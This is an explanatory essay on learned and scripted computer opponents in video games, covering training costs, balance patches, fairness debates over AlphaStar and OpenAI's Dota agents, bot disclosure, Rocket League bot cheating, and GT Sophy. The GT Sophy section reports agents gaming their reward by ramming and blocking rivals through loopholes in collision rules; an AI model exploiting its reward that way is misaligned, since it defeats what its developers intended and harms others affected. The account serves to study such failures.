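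Seven participants said control was important. A designer who worked with reinforcement learning described repeatedly setting a goal, training the agent, watching it and adjusting the parameters, with each round taking days. The designer compared the job to supplying props for an episode, because it involved creating conditions for interesting behaviour more than specifying the behaviour.

Scripted opponents do not always give designers control either, because the designer of a fight may not be able to edit the script. A designer at a large studio was frustrated because engineers had put most of the enemies' logic into sealed blocks of code inside the behaviour tree. One of the few changes the designer could make without an engineer was to reorder the blocks.

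All the reinforcement learning engineers said that agents needed a lot of experience in the game before training produced even early results. One recalled an agent that collected five samples a second, where a sample is roughly one step of play. The engineer said it needed "a couple of millions" of samples, which would take a couple of weeks. These figures are loose, since two million samples would take about five days at that rate, but even five days is a long time to wait before discovering a mistake in the reward. The engineers couldn't run their games faster because they lacked the computing power and the physics became unreliable at higher speeds. Bugs in the unfinished games, such as memory leaks and attacks that didn't work, also interrupted training.

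Opponents also had to run within tight time limits. An engineer who made bots for a sports game had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents on seven-year-old hardware, or an eighth of a millisecond each. An engineer on a shooter chose a utility system over neural networks because of similar limits.

Both groups found testing difficult. Three people who worked with reinforcement learning said they couldn't tell from training graphs how an agent would behave, so someone had to watch it play. A designer of scripted enemies warned that professional testers could mistake unusual but desirable behaviour for a bug. Small studios often had no testers and did everything themselves.

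A sample of seventeen people found through contacts can't show how common each problem was, and some of the technical complaints were specific to the training systems of the time. But later papers from people who build such agents describe similar difficulties. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) covers playtesting agents, which are automated players that look for faults during development. It reports that most game developers lack the expertise to write good reward functions, and that agents need frequent retraining because games in production change constantly. In 2026, Sestini and colleagues still listed controllability first among the requirements for learned opponents. Their list also included finding bugs before release and running on the player's own machine or a game server.

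Complexity causes some of these problems in both scripted and learned opponents. In 2005, Isla warned that adding complexity to a scripted opponent could make it slow and hard to direct, and that the worst effect was a confusing experience for the player. A very large behaviour tree may therefore be little easier to control than a learned policy.

### Why studios freeze their policies

A studio that freezes a policy before release can test the same opponent that customers will face. Suppose testers play 1,000 matches and never see the guard get stuck against a wall. They can be about 95% confident that this happens in fewer than 3 matches per 1,000, as long as customers play roughly as the testers did. If the policy keeps learning after release, that result applies only to the version they tested. Certification, the check that console makers do before allowing a game on sale, also covers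 only the version they receive.

Continued learning also lets players teach the opponent bad habits. In a hypothetical game, a guard estimates how likely the player is to leave by the left door, starting at 50%. After each match, it moves its estimate 20% of the way towards what the player just did. A player who leaves by the left door in ten easy matches raises the estimate to 95%. Then, in a match that matters, the guard watches the left door and the player leaves by the right one. If the guard learned on a central server from everyone's matches, a large enough group of players could mistrain it for everyone else.

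Players can also cause harm without meaning to, when agents imitate them. One participant told Jacob and colleagues from experience that imitating human behaviour without safeguards could produce toxic agents. The participant said such agents had improved a game's reviews for a time but damaged players' opinions of it in the long run.

If a policy learns separately on each player's machine, the copies of the game start to differ. A player might report that the guard never looks in the cellar, and the developers could not reproduce the fault without that player's weights. Advice from a friend or a published guide might no longer work. In some multiplayer games, each player's machine calculates the opponents' actions separately, so machines with different weights would soon produce different versions of the same match.

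The shadows in *Killer Instinct* and the ghosts in *Tekken 8* keep learning because each is supposed to copy a particular player, and people want them because they differ from one another. For a guard or a boss monster, a studio can get some of the benefit of continued learning by retraining the policy between updates.

### What a balance patch does to a trained policy

A policy with frozen weights can become outdated because studios keep changing the game. Balance patches, for example, adjust the strength of weapons, characters or abilities, usually because one of them has turned out to be too powerful.

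Suppose a fighter can throw a fireball that does 20 points of damage and hits half the time, or a kick that does 12 points and hits 70% of the time. The fireball averages 10 points and the kick 8.4, so the policy learns to prefer the fireball. A patch then cuts the fireball's damage to 12, and its average drops to 6. The policy still throws fireballs because its weights haven't changed. It would switch to the kick only if it received each attack's damage as an input and had trained with many different values.

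Changes in timing can do more harm. If the policy has learned to block 16 frames after an attack begins and a patch makes that attack land later, the fighter may have stopped blocking by the time it lands.

A new map or character can cause even bigger problems. Skarupke points out that when DeepMind first showed AlphaStar, the agent could play only one faction on one map. Skarupke thinks it would have played complete nonsense anywhere else, and retraining took days or weeks. A designer who has just finished a map wants to try it immediately. Shūkai's network avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on the other fighter's identity.

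Scripted opponents also break when the game changes. One engineer told Jacob and colleagues about a huge boss monster that the studio reused on a map designed for small creatures. Players hid where it couldn't reach them, and it stood still. The developers fixed this with an extra script that made the monster walk away to lure the player out before it attacked again. They could add it without changing the rest of the monster's behaviour tree. A scripted fighter may keep throwing fireballs after a patch weakens them, but a developer can find the rule responsible and change it. A utility system that reads the damage from the game's data will adjust automatically.

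### How far have costs fallen?

Training a strong opponent used to require a lot of computing power. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* describes an early version of OpenAI's *Dota 2* agents, which trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores and played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day.

Individuals could already train weaker agents on ordinary computers. In a bachelor's thesis, Opanowicz (2021) designed a network that could learn to play full matches of *StarCraft II* on one consumer PC with a single GPU, but claimed only "non-trivial performance" against the game's scripted opponents.

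More recent agents have achieved much better results on small budgets. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) presents an agent for *Generals.io*, a simple online strategy game in which players can't see most of the map. The agent first imitated human games and then improved through self-play. After 36 hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, it reached the top 0.003% of the human leaderboard, according to the paper. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the training would cost $108. Straka and Schmid, in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, then reached first place among more than 5,000 players, also on a modest budget. They dropped the imitation stage and several other refinements. (If the leaderboard was about that size for the earlier agent, its 0.003% can't be right, since that would be less than one player.)

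An agent called Ataraxos played the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer at the board game *Stratego*, winning 15 games, losing one and drawing four. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the agent had learned by playing 163 million games against itself. *Superhuman AI For Stratego Using Self-play Reinforcement Learning And Test-time Search* puts the cost at "merely a few thousand dollars".

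The closest recent example to a commercial studio's problem is an agent for the strategy game *Warcraft III*, which a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented on October 18, 2026. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that the agent wins 90% of its matches against the game's "insane" opponent, which sees the whole map and collects twice the normal income. ToraxXx trained the agent on one desktop computer and wrote no strategy by hand.

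Two choices helped limit the computation needed for training. The agent receives numbers, such as the position and health of each unit, so it doesn't need a large network to interpret the screen. A studio can do the same, because it has direct access to its own game's data. ToraxXx also kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half the time, because an agent that wins or loses 99 matches out of 100 has only one match with the opposite result to learn from.

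Voss reports that ToraxXx said such a project was a "big time investment" until recently. Part of the improvement came from running the game faster, possibly with help from coding agents (AI systems that write software). The faster speed addresses the complaint about five samples a second, and a studio with the game's source code should be able to increase it further.

The result still falls well short of AlphaStar's, because ToraxXx's agent beat a scripted opponent, not expert players. Voss doesn't give the training time or the number of matches behind the 90% figure. The agent was also meant to win. Faster training would give a designer more control, by allowing five attempts at the 15-second chase in a day instead of one a week. It would help readability less, because the studio would still have to decide what players should notice and find a way to train or script it.

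The computation needed to run a policy on customers' machines depends mainly on the policy's size. A small network with 50 inputs, two layers of 128 units and 10 outputs needs about 24,000 multiplications per decision, or about 580,000 for 24 opponents. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about 0.6 milliseconds, well within the three milliseconds that the sports-game engineer had. With a network of 100 million weights, the same processor would take 2.4 seconds for the 24 opponents.

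Larger networks usually need a GPU, which in most games is already rendering graphics. *Pluto*, a learned opponent for *StarCraft: Brood War*, uses a single network to play the whole game with all three factions. It requires an NVIDIA GPU with about 2.5 gigabytes of free memory. A gaming PC can easily spare that while running a game from 1998, but a new game may already be using all of the GPU's memory.

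## When is a computer opponent cheating?

The easiest way to strengthen an opponent is to give it more resources. A developer can double its income by changing one number, but teaching it to spend that income well takes far more work. Voss attributes the strength of *Warcraft III*'s "insane" opponent to its double income and full view of the map, not to clever strategy. Human players have to send scouts to see most of the map.

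### Why developers grant advantages

Soren Johnson, who worked on the *Civilization* series of strategy games, explained the practice in Game Developer's *Our Cheatin' Hearts* (2009). In a symmetrical game, the computer faces the same problems as the player and often can't compete without help. A real-time game limits how much a person can do at once, but *Civilization* players take turns and can think for as long as they like. Its developers therefore gave the computer bigger discounts on units, buildings and technology as the difficulty level rose, and charged it extra at the lowest levels.

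Johnson saw no such excuse in asymmetrical games. If a guard in the stealth game *Thief* could instantly spot a player hiding in the shadows, hiding would be pointless.

Some strategy games have one difficulty level at which both sides follow the same rules. According to *Fairness in computer AI*, a forum post apparently by a developer of *Sorcerer King*, the computer plays as well as it can at the "Intelligent" level and gets no extra money. Its bonuses get a 125% modifier at the next level and 200% at the one above. Players who choose the top level have less reason to complain that the game is unequal, because they asked for that.

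Large bonuses can still make a game worse. *AI, Difficulty Settings, and Fame* (2019), a post on a studio's forum, reports the complaint that such bonuses force people to play in a particular way. Suppose the player earns 100 gold a minute and the computer earns 200. The player is 1,000 gold behind after 10 minutes and 3,000 behind after 30, so building up peacefully gets worse the longer it lasts. The player has to attack early or find something the computer handles badly.

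A learned opponent could be hard to beat without bonuses, as Turn 10 intended when it trained the cars in *Forza Motorsport* to be fast without hidden help. But players may not welcome such an opponent. Vice's *The Modders Who Decided to Overhaul the AI in Civilization V* describes Vox Populi, a fan-made modification that makes the computer's rulers behave more like human rivals who want to win. One player asked for a version that was "at least possible to beat without cheating", meaning without the player having to cheat.

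### Which advantages do players resent?

*Civilization* players rarely objected to the discounts, which were too small to notice from turn to turn. They did object when the computer's units appeared from nowhere in unexplored territory. They also hated that the first game sometimes instantly gave the computer a "Wonder", a powerful building that only one side can complete.

The size of the player's loss doesn't explain this difference. Suppose a Wonder takes 400 units of production and both sides produce 20 a turn. The player needs 20 turns to build it, while a computer with a 25% discount needs 15. If both start together, the player loses 15 turns of work. The player would lose the same amount if the game handed the computer a finished Wonder on the 15th turn. But only the discount leaves a race that the player could have won by starting six turns earlier.

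Players can also feel cheated by an opponent that follows the rules. In the first *Civilization*, the computer's rulers declared war on a player who was leading in 1900 AD. Johnson thought most people would do the same to a human who was leading, but players felt the computer was ganging up on them. In *Civilization III*, the computer's rulers sold technology to poorer neighbours for whatever they could pay, a tactic the developers had copied from good players. The rulers ended up with similar technology, and players concluded the rulers had formed a cartel against humans. For the next game, the developers deliberately made the computer's rulers worse at trading with each other.

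Players accused *Puzzle Quest* of cheating, although it gave the computer no advantage. The player and the computer take turns matching coloured pieces, and new pieces fall in to replace them. About 2% of the time, three new pieces in a row happen to match and score again. Over 50 drops, the computer has a 64% chance of getting at least one free score. Players can't see how the game chooses the pieces, and many refused to believe the developers' assurances that it was fair.

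Johnson suggested letting these lucky drops happen only for the human, then openly strengthening the computer's equipment to compensate. This would remove the event that causes suspicion, but it would also replace a fair rule with a secret one, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's advice to address distrust through transparency.

### Rubber-banding

In racing games, developers often keep the cars close together with rubber-banding, which speeds up computer-driven cars when they fall behind the player and slows them down when they get ahead.

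In an invented example, the computer's car normally travels at 49 metres per second. It goes 1% faster for every 10 metres it trails the player, and 1% slower for every 10 metres it leads. Without this rubber-banding, a player who averages 50 metres per second would be 300 metres ahead after five minutes. With it, the lead stops growing at about 20 metres, because the computer's car is then going as fast as the player's. If the player spins and loses 100 metres, they regain about 95 of them relative to the other car within a minute, so little that happens before the last minute affects the finish.

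This keeps the race exciting for a beginner, but Johnson notes that players often spot it, which makes their wins less satisfying and their losses suspicious. *Mario Kart* uses a more popular version, in which item boxes give better items to drivers who are further back. Everyone can see this and benefit from it. In *Elastic Happiness*, Dash (2009) had some sympathy for players who objected to the American football series *Madden*, where the effect seemed heavy-handed. EA denies having used its patented difficulty adjustment there. Dash suspected that many people who complain would also refuse to let a nephew win at *Mario Kart*.

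### Advantages that nobody chose to grant

A program can react faster than a person, aim more precisely and read the game's data directly. Scripted opponents have these advantages too, but their developers decide rule by rule which data to use. Training teaches a learned opponent to use whatever helps it win. If its observations include the position of a player behind a wall, it will probably learn to act on that position, so developers have to decide what is fair when they choose its inputs.

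AlphaStar's developers allowed hidden information only during training. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a value function, a network that estimates who is winning and so helps to judge each action. The network received both players' observations. In a simplified experiment, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their matches against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. The finished agent doesn't need the value function to play, so it has no access to its opponent's hidden information during a match.

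OpenAI's *Dota 2* agents had an obvious speed advantage at first. They read the game state every four frames, so an event was on average 1.5 frames old when they noticed it, and they could respond one frame later. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman multiplied these 2.5 frames by 33 milliseconds to get an average reaction time of 82.5 milliseconds. Before a public match that August, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds, which it considered much closer to human. OpenAI saw no change in how the agents played and credited their strength to teamwork.

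The slower reactions did not change what the agents could see of the game. Brockman argued that they received only information a human was allowed to see. But they received all of it at once, including every visible hero's health, position and items, while people have to move their view around the map, as The Register (2018) pointed out. OpenAI estimated that it would need thousands more GPUs to give the agents pictures instead.

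### Was AlphaStar playing fairly?

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the agent averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that its average delay between observing and acting was 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

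Five days after publishing this, DeepMind clarified that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

The averages had hidden these bursts. An agent that makes 500 actions a minute in battle and 150 the rest of the time averages only 185 if battles take up a tenth of the match. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) found similar bursts in the recordings. In the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar, MaNa's fastest five seconds reached 615 actions a minute, but he was mostly switching between groups of his own units early in the game. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds reached 495, during a battle, with each action aimed precisely.

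Korzekwa also examined 15 matches between professionals, whose fastest bursts in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions a minute. AlphaStar needed nearly 500 even in its slowest win over MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that speed had substantially influenced the result. This is more convincing than DeepMind's original explanation because Korzekwa's analysis separates useful actions from nervous tapping.

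The effect of AlphaStar's view of the map is harder to judge. MaNa won a later match against a version that had to move a camera like a human player. But that version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the version that had beaten him, and MaNa also found a serious flaw in how it managed its units.

DeepMind worked with TLO to tighten the limits for its next test (DeepMind, 2019). The final AlphaStar used a camera and could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It still reached Grandmaster and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. This shows that AlphaStar did not need unlimited speed to play very well, but not whether it could have beaten the best professionals under the same limits.

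The agent still had some advantages. It could target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person could, and it could select any group of its units, though Vinyals and colleagues thought it made little use of either ability. They also acknowledged that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches. TLO approved the conditions, but he had helped to set them and is one of the paper's authors.

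A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* called the debate misguided, because someone who accepted the limit on speed could still object to the agent's perfect precision, and then to its ability to see a whole screen at once. That is true if the aim is to match human abilities exactly, but limits can also make a game better. In the AlphaStar team's experiments, a higher limit on actions made the agent weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. MaNa told Vice that the limits made for "compelling games", which matters more to a studio than whether they reproduce human physical limits.

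In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged T1, the world champions at the team game *League of Legends*, to play his company's AI model Grok 5 in 2026 under stricter limits. The last row below lists the conditions, as reported in GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*.

| Agent | What it can see | Reactions | Speed of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Dota 2* agents, August 2018 | All visible information at once | 200 milliseconds | One look at the game every four frames |
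| AlphaStar, December 2018 | All visible information at once | 350 milliseconds on average | Bursts of about 500 a minute or more |
| AlphaStar, final version, 2019 | A camera view and an overview map | 110 milliseconds, plus an average of 370 between looks | At most 22 different actions in five seconds |
| Grok 5, proposed | Only the monitor, through a camera | No faster than a human | No faster than a human |

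T1 accepted, and Sheep Esports reported that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, was open to discussing the match. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the match had taken place. Using a camera would remove the advantage of direct access to data. But "no faster than human" could refer to average speed or to speed in short bursts, the same ambiguity that caused the argument over AlphaStar, and neither condition covers precision.

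### Should players know that an opponent is a computer?

Everyone who faced AlphaStar on the public server had agreed that they might play against it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes a checkbox that let European players opt in, and most did. They didn't know which match was against the computer, because DeepMind wanted to measure AlphaStar's strength without people preparing for it and had it play under anonymous names. DeepMind stopped one test early because players had identified the agent after 50 games, and it used several accounts for the final version.

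Bots that pass for people, like those in *PUBG*, have commercial value because players tend to enjoy a match more when they believe their opponent is human. Zhang and colleagues wanted Shūkai to avoid detection, and they also hoped to prevent actions that looked illogical and put players off. The second goal doesn't require secrecy, because an opponent can play like a person without posing as one.

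The objection to disguising bots as human players is that players care whom they have beaten. Someone who climbs a ranking by defeating disguised bots gets a false idea of how they compare with other people. They may also spend money on a costume to show off to opponents who are actually bots. Players who later find the bots in their match records may start to doubt their other wins.

A studio could copy AlphaStar's arrangement by telling players that some matches include bots without saying which ones. Players could refuse, and those who agreed would still experience most matches as contests with people. But some would blame every strange defeat on a bot, as *Puzzle Quest*'s players blamed bad luck on cheating. During AlphaStar's test, people searched their matches for signs of the agent and posted recordings of suspected encounters.

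Two laws may apply. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so the Act might require a studio to disclose a learned opponent but not a scripted one. A California law bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale. Lawmakers mainly had chatbots and social media accounts in mind, and it is unclear how either law treats a silent opponent in a game.

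### When players use the bots to cheat

*Rocket League* is a football game played with cars. Hobbyists used reinforcement learning to train a bot called Nexto, which people could play against outside the official online matches. *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League* reports that Nexto learned by playing against itself for about 250,000 hours (29 years), and that its developers thought it played as well as the top 1% of human players.

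In late 2022, the Rocket League bot Nexto began to appear in ranked matches. According to Kotaku, someone had taken it from its public repository and built separate software to run it online. The community that trained Nexto had restricted its own tools to prevent this, and condemned the cheating in PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League*. The game's developer, Psyonix, said only a small number of players were involved.

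A few cheats can still spoil many matches. The ranking system moves a bot upward until it wins about half the time, so bots collect near the top, where there are fewer players. If 1% of the players at a given rank were running bots, an honest player would meet at least one in about 5% of three-a-side matches, because each match has five other players.

Psyonix banned a number of accounts in January 2023. PC Gamer's *Psyonix unleashes 'banwave' against the Rocket League bot menace* reports that the studio expected the bans to cover most accounts that had used bots, added a "cheating" option for reporting players, and promised more countermeasures. Psyonix_Devin, posting for the studio, said it had zero tolerance for bots in online play but invited people interested in bots to work with Psyonix. Insider Gaming later reported complaints that bots and network attacks were ruining ranked matches,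 but did not specify whether the bots were learned.

Because of this case, Nexto's developers planned to keep their next bot within their core group. A studio would face a similar risk if it put a strong policy on customers' machines, where someone could copy it. Handicaps might not help, because whoever copied the policy could leave out any delay or skipped actions the studio had added outside the network. The studio could keep the policy on its own servers, but would then have to pay for computation during every match.

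This risk is probably a minor reason for the rarity of learned opponents. It hardly affects single-player games, where a copied guard or monster would give nobody an advantage over other people. Studios that avoid learned opponents still face it, since hobbyists trained Nexto without needing Psyonix to release one. The risk matters most for strong bots in ranked games, whose studios already need defences against other cheating software.

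## What happens when a learned opponent exploits its reward?

People used Nexto to cheat despite its makers' efforts to prevent it, but a learned opponent can also go wrong without anyone misusing it. Its reward only roughly describes, in numbers, what the studio wants, and the opponent will learn to exploit any difference between the two. This happened with GT Sophy, the AI driver that Sony's research division, Sony AI, built for *Gran Turismo* with Polyphony Digital, the Sony studio that makes the games.

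### Eight terms for good driving

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain how they trained GT Sophy in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. *Gran Turismo Sport* ran only on PlayStations and only in real time, so they typically used 10 to 20 consoles, each running up to 20 cars. Ten times a second, GT Sophy received the state of its own car, the shape of the next six seconds of track, and the positions and movements of nearby cars, then chose how much to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Within a few hours, it learned to get around the track, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human drivers in a reference set. It needed at least nine more days to gain the last few tenths of a second.

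The reward was a weighted sum of eight terms, and the team set the weights by hand.

| Term | What it adds or subtracts |
|---|---|
| Progress | Adds the metres covered along the centre of the track, but nothing while the car is off the course |
| Off course | Subtracts time spent off the course, multiplied by speed squared (or by speed on the fastest track) |
| Wall contact | Subtracts time spent touching a wall, multiplied by speed squared |
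| Tyre slip | Subtracts for tyres sliding in a direction they aren't pointing (not used on the fastest track) |
| Passing | Adds the metres gained on a nearby opponent and subtracts the metres lost |
| Any collision | Subtracts a fixed amount for touching another car, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end collision | Subtracts the square of the difference in velocity when the agent hits a car in front |
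| Unsporting collision | Subtracts an extra fixed amount for collisions that are probably the agent's fault (fastest track only) |

Several details of the reward are meant to close loopholes. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* gives the example of cutting corners, which the reward discourages by giving nothing for progress while the car is off the course. The passing term was necessary because an agent rewarded only for progress would settle in behind a fast opponent rather than risk overtaking. This term penalises losing ground to an opponent as much as it rewards gaining it. Otherwise, the agent could repeatedly fall back 10 metres and regain them, collecting the same reward each time.

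The discount factor was 0.9896 per step, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 30 seconds away for about 4%. In the published *Peer Review File*, J. Christian Gerdes, a reviewer who works on automated race cars, suggested that the passing reward covered too short a time for the agent to learn patience. An experienced driver may follow a rival for several corners to set up a pass, while GT Sophy tended to take the first opportunity.

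### The test race before the event

Collisions were the hardest part to describe. Racing rules tolerate some accidental contact, and judges called stewards decide whether to penalize anyone, based partly on what happened to the other car. The data GT Sophy received from the game showed that two cars had touched but not who was to blame.

*Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic, 2022) describes how the team began by penalising every collision. The agent became too cautious, braking around other cars and giving way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone else to pass, and then drove on alone.

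The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that GT Sophy caused. They didn't have enough labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so they talked to stewards and wrote the rules by hand. Every version had loopholes, and the agent learned to hit opponents in ways the rules didn't count.

GT Sophy was due to race four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* drivers on 2 July 2021. Just over a week earlier, it raced some of Polyphony's best players. The agents hacked their reward by ramming cars out of the way and blocking too aggressively when rivals tried to pass. The feedback was that officials at the real event would disqualify the agents for poor sportsmanship.

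The team had a week to fix it. They went back to penalising every collision, but only lightly, and added larger penalties for the worst ones. This was meant to discourage all contact, especially ramming, without making the agent avoid every nearby car. They then trained new agents and tested them to choose the best. Gran Turismo's website quotes Peter Wurman, who led the project, as saying "we all underestimated how hard it would be" to get sportsmanship right.

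### Why the size of a penalty matters so much

An invented example shows how the same penalty can produce a bully or a coward. Suppose an agent is behind a slower car. Ramming it out of the way gains 5 points and always involves contact. A clean pass gains 3 but causes accidental contact 20% of the time. Staying behind gains nothing. If each contact costs w, the expected rewards are:

- ramming: 5 − w
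- a clean pass: 3 − 0.2w
- staying behind: 0

The agent rams when w is below 2.5, passes cleanly when w is between 2.5 and 15, and never passes when w is above 15. The designer wants the middle range but can't see where it begins or ends without training agents and watching them.

The range also depends on how often a clean pass goes wrong:

| Clean passes that end in contact | The agent rams | The agent passes cleanly | The agent stays behind |
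|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | w below 2.1 | w from 2.1 to 60 | w above 60 |
| 20% | w below 2.5 | w from 2.5 to 15 | w above 15 |
| 80% | w below 5 | Never | w above 5 |

This helps explain why a penalty for every collision failed in the early tests but worked later. MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic attribute the change to better driving around other cars and better opponents in training. In the example, no penalty gives the right behaviour if accidents are too common, but a more skilful driver has fewer accidents, so a much wider range of penalties works.

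Suppose instead that the agent finds a loophole, a way to shove another car that the rules don't count as its fault. The shove is then worth 5 whatever the value of w, while a clean pass is worth at most 3. Raising w makes this worse, because it punishes only the accidents. But if every contact carries a penalty of 3, the shove is worth 2 and the clean pass 2.4. A crude rule that is sometimes unfair to the agent can therefore work better than a more precise rule with a loophole.

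### Defeat in July, victory in October

The redesigned agents behaved well enough to stay in the July event. They received two collision infractions and one warning, compared with one infraction for the humans. The humans won the event 86–70. GT Sophy won the first two of three races and led 40–38, but the last race, at the Circuit de la Sarthe, counted double, and the humans came first, second, fifth and seventh in it.

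GT Sophy had been timid at Sarthe. It drove more slowly than it needed to when a car was 40 to 80 metres ahead, and on the last lap it braked and let Tomoaki Yamanaka retake second place. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) gives several causes. The agent had rarely trained with cars at that distance, and it relied too heavily on an input that indicated only whether any car was within 75 metres. Its training opponents had been too slow to retake a position, so it had little practice at defending one. Another GT Sophy car spun off because it switched mid-corner from a policy for driving alone to a more cautious one for traffic. The new collision penalties may also have contributed, but these findings show that an agent can be timid for reasons unrelated to its reward.

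The team had 111 days before the rematch. They replaced the two policies with one, enlarged the network, added practice at catching distant cars, and trained against better opponents. On 21 October, GT Sophy took first and second place in all three races and won 104–52.

The winning agents still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. In the *Peer Review File*, the team also admits that GT Sophy sometimes got a penalty there for trying to pass in the final chicane, a tight sequence of bends, although they had tried hard to discourage this.

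Wurman and colleagues removed or changed parts of the October design to see which ones mattered. They trained new agents and raced them in teams of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy at Sarthe, counting "questionable collisions" to roughly estimate how many penalties stewards might give. When they removed parts of the collision penalty, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

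The choice of training opponents also affected how the agents drove. Agents that trained only against the game's scripted cars caused many collisions, because those cars behaved too much alike to prepare the agents for anything else. Agents that trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away and became uncompetitive. This resembles the 80% row in the table. A developer who looked only at the reward would have missed the cause, because the agents differed in their training opponents.

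### From champion to paid extra

Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) traces how the research agent became part of *Gran Turismo 7*:

| Release | Date | What players received |
|---|---|---|
| First release | February 2023 | A limited-time mode on four tracks |
| 2.0 | November 2023 | A permanent opponent that could drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Custom races on a choice of 19 tracks |
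| 3.0 | December 2025 | Races in the $29.99 Power Pack, including full race weekends with practice and qualifying |

Sony AI no longer aimed for GT Sophy to beat champions. According to GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next*, it deliberately made version 2.0 less than superhuman. The team had tried several handicaps, including ignoring the agent's controls at random moments so that it had to recover. In version 2.1, players could change more settings, such as the parts and tuning of GT Sophy's cars and how quickly they use up tyres and fuel (Sony AI, 2025).

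The collision problem returned as the agent learned to drive more cars on more crowded tracks. In *From Hypothesis to Reality* (MacAlpine, Seno and colleagues, 2024), Alisa Devlic recalls that the more precisely the team tried to define a collision, the more aggressive the agent became. The team improved the agent's behaviour by changing the number of opponents and their starting positions, and adjusting the sportsmanship rewards for groups of cars driving close together.

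The team also saw unexpected behaviour when it tried to slow GT Sophy down by encouraging it to explore different amounts of tyre slip. In an extreme version of this experiment, the agent learned to drive slower by drifting and spinning through full circles while still moving along the track. The researchers hadn't planned this, but they liked it enough to train it deliberately for an exhibition. Unexpected behaviour that appeals to an audience in a show is a fault in a race, which is one reason why developers have to judge it themselves instead of relying on the reward.

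A later experimental version used the reward to control difficulty. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption* explains that the team added penalties for tyre wear and fuel use and let players choose from five levels of pace. At the slower settings, the agent did more to save its tyres. This is a more natural handicap than ignoring controls, because human drivers also slow down to save tyres. Polyphony also made GT Sophy easier to understand by displaying emoticons above its cars. These depend on the racing situation and don't come from the policy, so they work much like the barks in *Halo*.

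Players disagree about whether GT Sophy drives with etiquette. A poster in the forum thread *Your Experiences With GT Sophy* complained of "getting punted and divebombed a lot" at higher difficulties and said it had skill but "no etiquette". The reviewer in GTPlanet's *Hands On With Gran Turismo Sophy* thought it did drive with etiquette. We can't tell from two opinions how often the released agent hits players' cars, and Sony AI's account of the releases gives no collision rates.

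### Setting limits instead of penalties

A designer would find it easier to ask for "contact in no more than 1% of passes" than to guess how large the penalty for each contact should be. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included two interns at the game company Ubisoft, proposes a way to set such limits for game characters.

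They first measured how hard it is to set penalties by hand. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward:

| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met every requirement and did the task well |
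|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A skilled engineer would search more cleverly than this, but each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the main reward and adds limits:

maximise J(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for each unwanted behaviour k

J(π) is the expected reward, as before. Cₖ(π) is how often behaviour k occurs under the policy π, and dₖ is the highest rate the designer will accept. At each step of play, the program records 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the share of the time the agent spends doing it.

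The training program then adjusts each penalty weight λₖ automatically:

new λₖ = old λₖ + η × (observed rate − dₖ), but never below zero

The number η controls how much the penalty changes. The penalty rises when the agent breaks the limit and falls when it stays within it. A lower penalty lets the agent concentrate on its main task.

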